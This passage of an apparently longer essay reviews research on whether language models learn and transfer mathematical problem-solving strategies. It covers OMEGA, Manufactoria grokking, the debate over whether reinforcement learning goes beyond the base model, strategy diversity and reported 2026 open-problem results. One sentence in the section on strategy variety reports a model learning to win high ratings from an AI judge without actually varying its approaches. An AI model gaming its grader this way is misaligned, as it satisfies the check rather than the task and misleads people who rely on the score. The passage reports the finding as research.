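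*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) returns to search. Its method represents a formula as a tree of operations, records how the system moves from many starting points, and looks for the formula that fits best. According to the paper, the trained transformers search only locally and don't guarantee finding the best formula. If no formula in a fixed family works, a complete search can establish that, whereas 50 bad guesses from a transformer cannot.

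### Cues, examples and checkers

The students working on Lyapunov functions lacked examples more than cues. The transformers trained on a million systems, and a student who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 80 years of full-time work. People must learn from far fewer examples, so a cue that narrows the search helps them more. The bread-and-butter labels were such a cue, and a program's stated result similarly narrows the search for a model looking for a loop invariant.

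A checker could help people as much as it helps models. Suppose a student thinks of colouring the chessboard but colours whole rows alternately black and white. Vertical dominoes cover one square of each colour, but a horizontal domino covers two of the same. This counterexample shows that neighbours in a row must differ too, which gives the chessboard pattern. Each failed attempt narrows the next one, as it did with the loop. Students can do the checking themselves instead of using a solver, and Schoenfeld's question "how does it help you?" prompts much the same check.

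Checking proposals did not give anyone the idea of colouring the board. A language model can easily get that idea for this puzzle, because the solution appears on many web pages, some of which describe the board as a floor. A model that answers "impossible" and explains the colours has probably shown only that it remembers the solution.

Small changes to the puzzle would test more, as Huang and colleagues' hard versions did for competition problems. The two corners at the ends of the top row have opposite colours, and a board without them is easy to cover, with three dominoes in the top row and 28 in the rows below. A model that answers "impossible" is repeating the old solution. If someone instead removes the two neighbours of one corner, and two squares of the other colour elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the isolated corner. A solver has to know that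 equal numbers of the two colours do not prove that a covering exists.

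## Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems?

Training usually helps a model solve new problems that resemble the ones it practised, and sometimes problems that combine practised skills in new ways. Controlled tests show almost no gain on problems that need a strategy missing from the practice. But those tests used small models, and in 2026 much larger models solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nobody has shown that teaching heuristics explicitly contributed to that success.

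### Four distances from practice

Suppose a learner has practised only the board puzzle, in which each move replaces two of the numbers 1 to 10 with their difference. Test problems can fall into four levels, depending on how much they differ from that puzzle.

| Distance | Test problem | What the learner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The same game with the numbers 1 to 1998 | Repeat the odd-or-even argument |
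| New wording | Piles of 1 to 10 stones, where a move takes stones equally from two piles until one is empty | Recognise the same game |
| New combination | Which numbers can be the last one on the board? | Combine the invariant with working backwards |
| New strategy | The olympiad problem about sunny lines | Think of induction, which the practice never used |

In the third problem, the invariant rules out the even numbers, and working backwards shows that 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are all possible. To finish on 7, for example, the learner can save the 10 for the last move and try to get 3 from the other nine numbers.

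Most of the gains described so far are at the first two distances. Priming helped Llama on new Countdown games, instruction by problem type helped pupils with reworded problems, and the students in Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment improved on the kinds of problems they had practised. The Lyapunov transformers went a little further, because they also solved systems the researchers built by a different method. Schoenfeld's semester course may have reached the third distance, but Wilson and Smith found that the strategies they taught did not transfer to new topics.

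The gains from training with a list of heuristics shrink as the test problems become less like the practice problems. Averaged over the three models that Song and colleagues trained, accuracy rose over the untrained models by 5.2 points on the original MATH problems, 4.1 points on versions that can be solved by the same method, and 1.8 points on harder versions that need a new one.

### Tests that make the old method fail

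In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built tests with problems less similar to those a model had practised. They wrote 40 templates from which a program generates problems and their answers, so they could control what a model practised. They distinguished three kinds of generalisation, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

Exploratory tests use harder problems of a type the model has practised, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising with an eight-sided one. Compositional tests combine skills that the model practised separately. For example, a model that has practised finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.

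Transformative tests look like the practice problems, but the practised method fails or becomes impractically long. One practice problem is to solve −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0. The model can list the fractions that could be solutions and try them until it finds 5, 3 and −4/9. The test equation is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no fractional solutions. The solver has to think of substituting x = t − 2/t, which turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This becomes a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4, and both give x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196.

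Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. The model had solved about 30% of logic puzzles before training. Its accuracy on them rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels it had practised and by 53 points one level higher. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common factors, accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% after training on levels 1 to 4.

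The model often solved more than 69% of problems that needed a single practised skill, but it usually gained only a few points, or none, on problems that combined two. Its two largest gains on combined problems were 7.5 and 15 points, and these shrank when the researchers replaced one of the practised skills with a similar one. Improving on combined problems may therefore require practice in the exact skills they combine.

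On the transformative problems, accuracy stayed at or near zero in most tests. It rose by 10 points in one test, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on simple cases. In another test, which asked for the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows), accuracy rose by 56 points on the practised kind of problem but fell from 70% to 40% on the kind that needed a new approach. Practising one method had apparently made the model less likely to use another.

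This is good evidence that narrow practice does not produce new strategies by itself. It is weaker evidence about large models trained on many kinds of problem, because a model that has seen only one method succeed has not been trained to look for others.

Some of the failures in OMEGA came from poor control. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, whose accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. The chains of thought of one of them, DeepSeek-R1, showed that in about 38% of its wrong answers at the easiest level, it had found the right answer and then changed it. On the matrix problems, calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning at level 1 to less than 40% at level 7, and guesses about the answer took up more of it. Its calculations were mostly correct.

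### From no solutions to all of them

*OMEGA* left open whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it could not do at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have read the solutions. One kind of factory part removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other kind adds a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

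Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO didn't help, because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. Even one success in a group of 16 attempts would have helped, since GRPO would have scored it about 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average.

Sun and colleagues got around this by first rewarding partial success, measured by the share of test cases a factory handled correctly. After about 100 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely, but its occasional successes gave it something to learn from. They then rewarded only complete solutions. Accuracy changed little for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

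This experiment comes closer than any earlier one to showing that reinforcement learning taught a model a strategy it did not have. The base model may still have known parts of the strategy from ordinary programming. The method also depends on partial credit, which is easy to give in programming but hard to give in mathematics, where a program usually checks only the final answer. The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution.

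An alternative to partial credit was to train on easier puzzles first, but whether this helped depended on the type of puzzle. Puzzles about matching other colour patterns prepared the model well, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as digits of a number did not. This fits Sweller's view that people mainly transfer knowledge of particular types of problem.

Sun and colleagues then tested how far such learning carries over. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating polygons, with 1,000 practice problems in each of six families. The table compares the results with those from *OMEGA*.

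| Kind of test | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) | Simulation programs (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions | Large gains in some areas, small ones in others | 50–75% one level up, under 10% at the hard level |
| New combinations | Usually a few points or nothing | 60–70%, from near zero |
| New strategies | At or near zero in most tests | Near zero |

The model combined programming skills better than mathematical ones, probably because a programmer can join code for a moving box to code for gravity without a new idea. Seeing that polynomials, like whole numbers, have common divisors takes more insight. In the last kind of test, special starting conditions make a ball repeat its path exactly. Sun and colleagues say these problems require the solver to discover new invariants, and training didn't help the model do that.

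### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The Manufactoria result matters because many researchers believe that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They test this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting how many problems they solve at least once.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A. Training has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

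Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

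A base model could produce some of these extra answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems that the models seldom solved. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result on these problems, although the check covered few of them. They also found that a model could gain new patterns of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

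*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The table counts the questions that a model solved at least once before training, after training, or both.

| Trained model | Both | Only after training | Only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion weights (second version) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
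| Skywork, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some gaps are small enough to be luck, such as Phi-4's 23 losses against 16 gains, but a gap of 175 losses against 48 gains is too large for that. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved only 30%, while the starting model solved 40%.

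ProRL had been the main evidence for the opposite view. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained it for much longer than usual, with steps to keep it exploring, and reported in 2025 that this expanded what the model could solve, especially on puzzles where the starting model was weak. *The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with that paper, supports part of the claim. ProRL kept its lead on three types of puzzle even at the largest number of attempts, and most of its 48 new questions were outside mathematics.

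In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome depends on the task, the training data and the starting model. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. When the model was allowed 1,024 attempts, its score fell on most mathematics tests but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. Adding 5,000 programming problems to training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

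They explain both directions by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose a model chooses small cases 50% of the time, contradiction 30% and an invariant 20%. In their mathematical model, if the training problems reward small cases and contradiction equally, and invariants less, training eventually removes invariants and keeps the other two in their original proportions. On a new problem that the model treats as similar, it now chooses contradiction 30/80 of the time, or 37.5%. Problems that need contradiction become easier and problems that need an invariant become impossible, although the model has learned no new strategy. The argument relies on strong simplifying assumptions, but it shows why a higher score after many attempts does not prove that the model learned a new strategy.

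Cheng and colleagues also grouped solutions to 240 questions by main idea. In 16 attempts per question, the base model used an average of 3.24 approaches and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that never appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. For one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search, a much faster method. These approaches may have been rare in the base model rather than new. An approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

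A small amount of teaching may help models solve problems beyond their previous limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then chose 20 problems near that limit, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and continued with reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times on five models. With 256 attempts per problem, the models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than before training, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score by half a point. The test problems were competition mathematics, like the training problems. The design also can't show whether the models learned new strategies from the teacher's solutions or only got past the point where every attempt fails.

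Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics seems mostly to change how often a model chooses each strategy. It can do more when the model gets some initial help on problems it always fails, such as partial credit or a few worked solutions. The dispute over whether training teaches new strategies matters less than it seems if models are judged as students are, by whether they pick the right strategy unprompted. A strategy that a model uses once in 10,000 attempts has no practical use, so training that makes it common is a real gain, provided other strategies don't disappear.

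### How many ways can a model solve a problem?

A solver with several strategies has something to try when the usual one fails. *Beyond Accuracy* measured how many strategies models know. The researchers sorted people's solutions to 80 competition problems, posted on the competition mathematics website Art of Problem Solving, into 217 strategies. They counted two solutions as different strategies only if the decisive idea differed.

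One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one out. A solver can count the towers for each missing colour and add 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. A neater way is to put the leftover cube on top. Every tower of eight then matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260 such arrangements.

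| Model | Problems solved with one solution (of 80) | Valid strategies when asked for several | Human strategies found (of 217) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 110 | 100 |

All four models solved almost every problem but found far fewer strategies than the human solvers. Together they found 36 of the 37 human strategies in algebra but only 38 of 53 in geometry, where a good solution often needs an added point or line. They also found 50 valid strategies that were not in the human collection, mostly in combinatorics and probability. Even with three runs per model on 20 of the problems, the best model found only 39 of 55 human strategies.

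The comparison favours the people, because many of them contributed to the website over years, while each model answered once. The models also gave short answers, and might have been able to produce strategies they didn't list. The problems and solutions are public, so many of these strategies may have been in the models' training data. The results are therefore better evidence of the range of strategies a model readily offers than of its ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

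Training a model to vary its approaches is difficult. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that common measures of variety mostly pick up differences in wording. Reinforcement learning designed to preserve those measures succeeded, but the number of distinct approaches still declined. Rewarding the model whenever another language model judged its approaches to be different taught it to get high ratings from that judge, but did not broaden its approaches. Different approaches among the candidate solutions did help when a system could choose between many attempts.

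### Open problems solved in 2026

The strongest evidence that models can handle unfamiliar mathematics comes from previously unsolved problems. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven, usually without a person suggesting a method.

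On the same day, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient program can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. Such an expert judgement is better evidence of a new idea than any score on a set of generated problems.

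People gave more direction in the most famous case. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So some of the control, in Schoenfeld's sense, came from a person, at least at the start.

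These models could not have remembered the solutions, because none existed, which answers the main worry about tests on published problems. Their success also makes the near-zero results on transformative problems look like a limit of small models and narrow training. But it does not show that anyone taught the models heuristics. A model that succeeds after a single prompt may have learned its strategies from mathematical text, from rewards for correct answers or from explicit instruction during training. It may also have tried a very large number of ideas before one worked. To show that explicit teaching helped, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, only one of them with named strategies, and compare them fairly on open problems.

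Models have solved open problems, but they still do some unfamiliar work poorly. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research on AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt is the same failure of control that Schoenfeld saw in most of his students.

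One likely reason for the difference is that a proof can be checked. A model working on a theorem can find out that an idea has failed and try another, but no program can check whether a research report has missed the main point. Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that models check their own reasoning much less on open-ended problems, which would fit this explanation. They also contrast OpenAI's 2026 proof of Navier–Stokes blowup, in which solutions to the equations of fluid flow become infinite in a finite time, with models' failures on simple tasks such as multiplication. The studies they cite for those failures date from 2023 to 2025, so the contrast may be smaller for the newest models.
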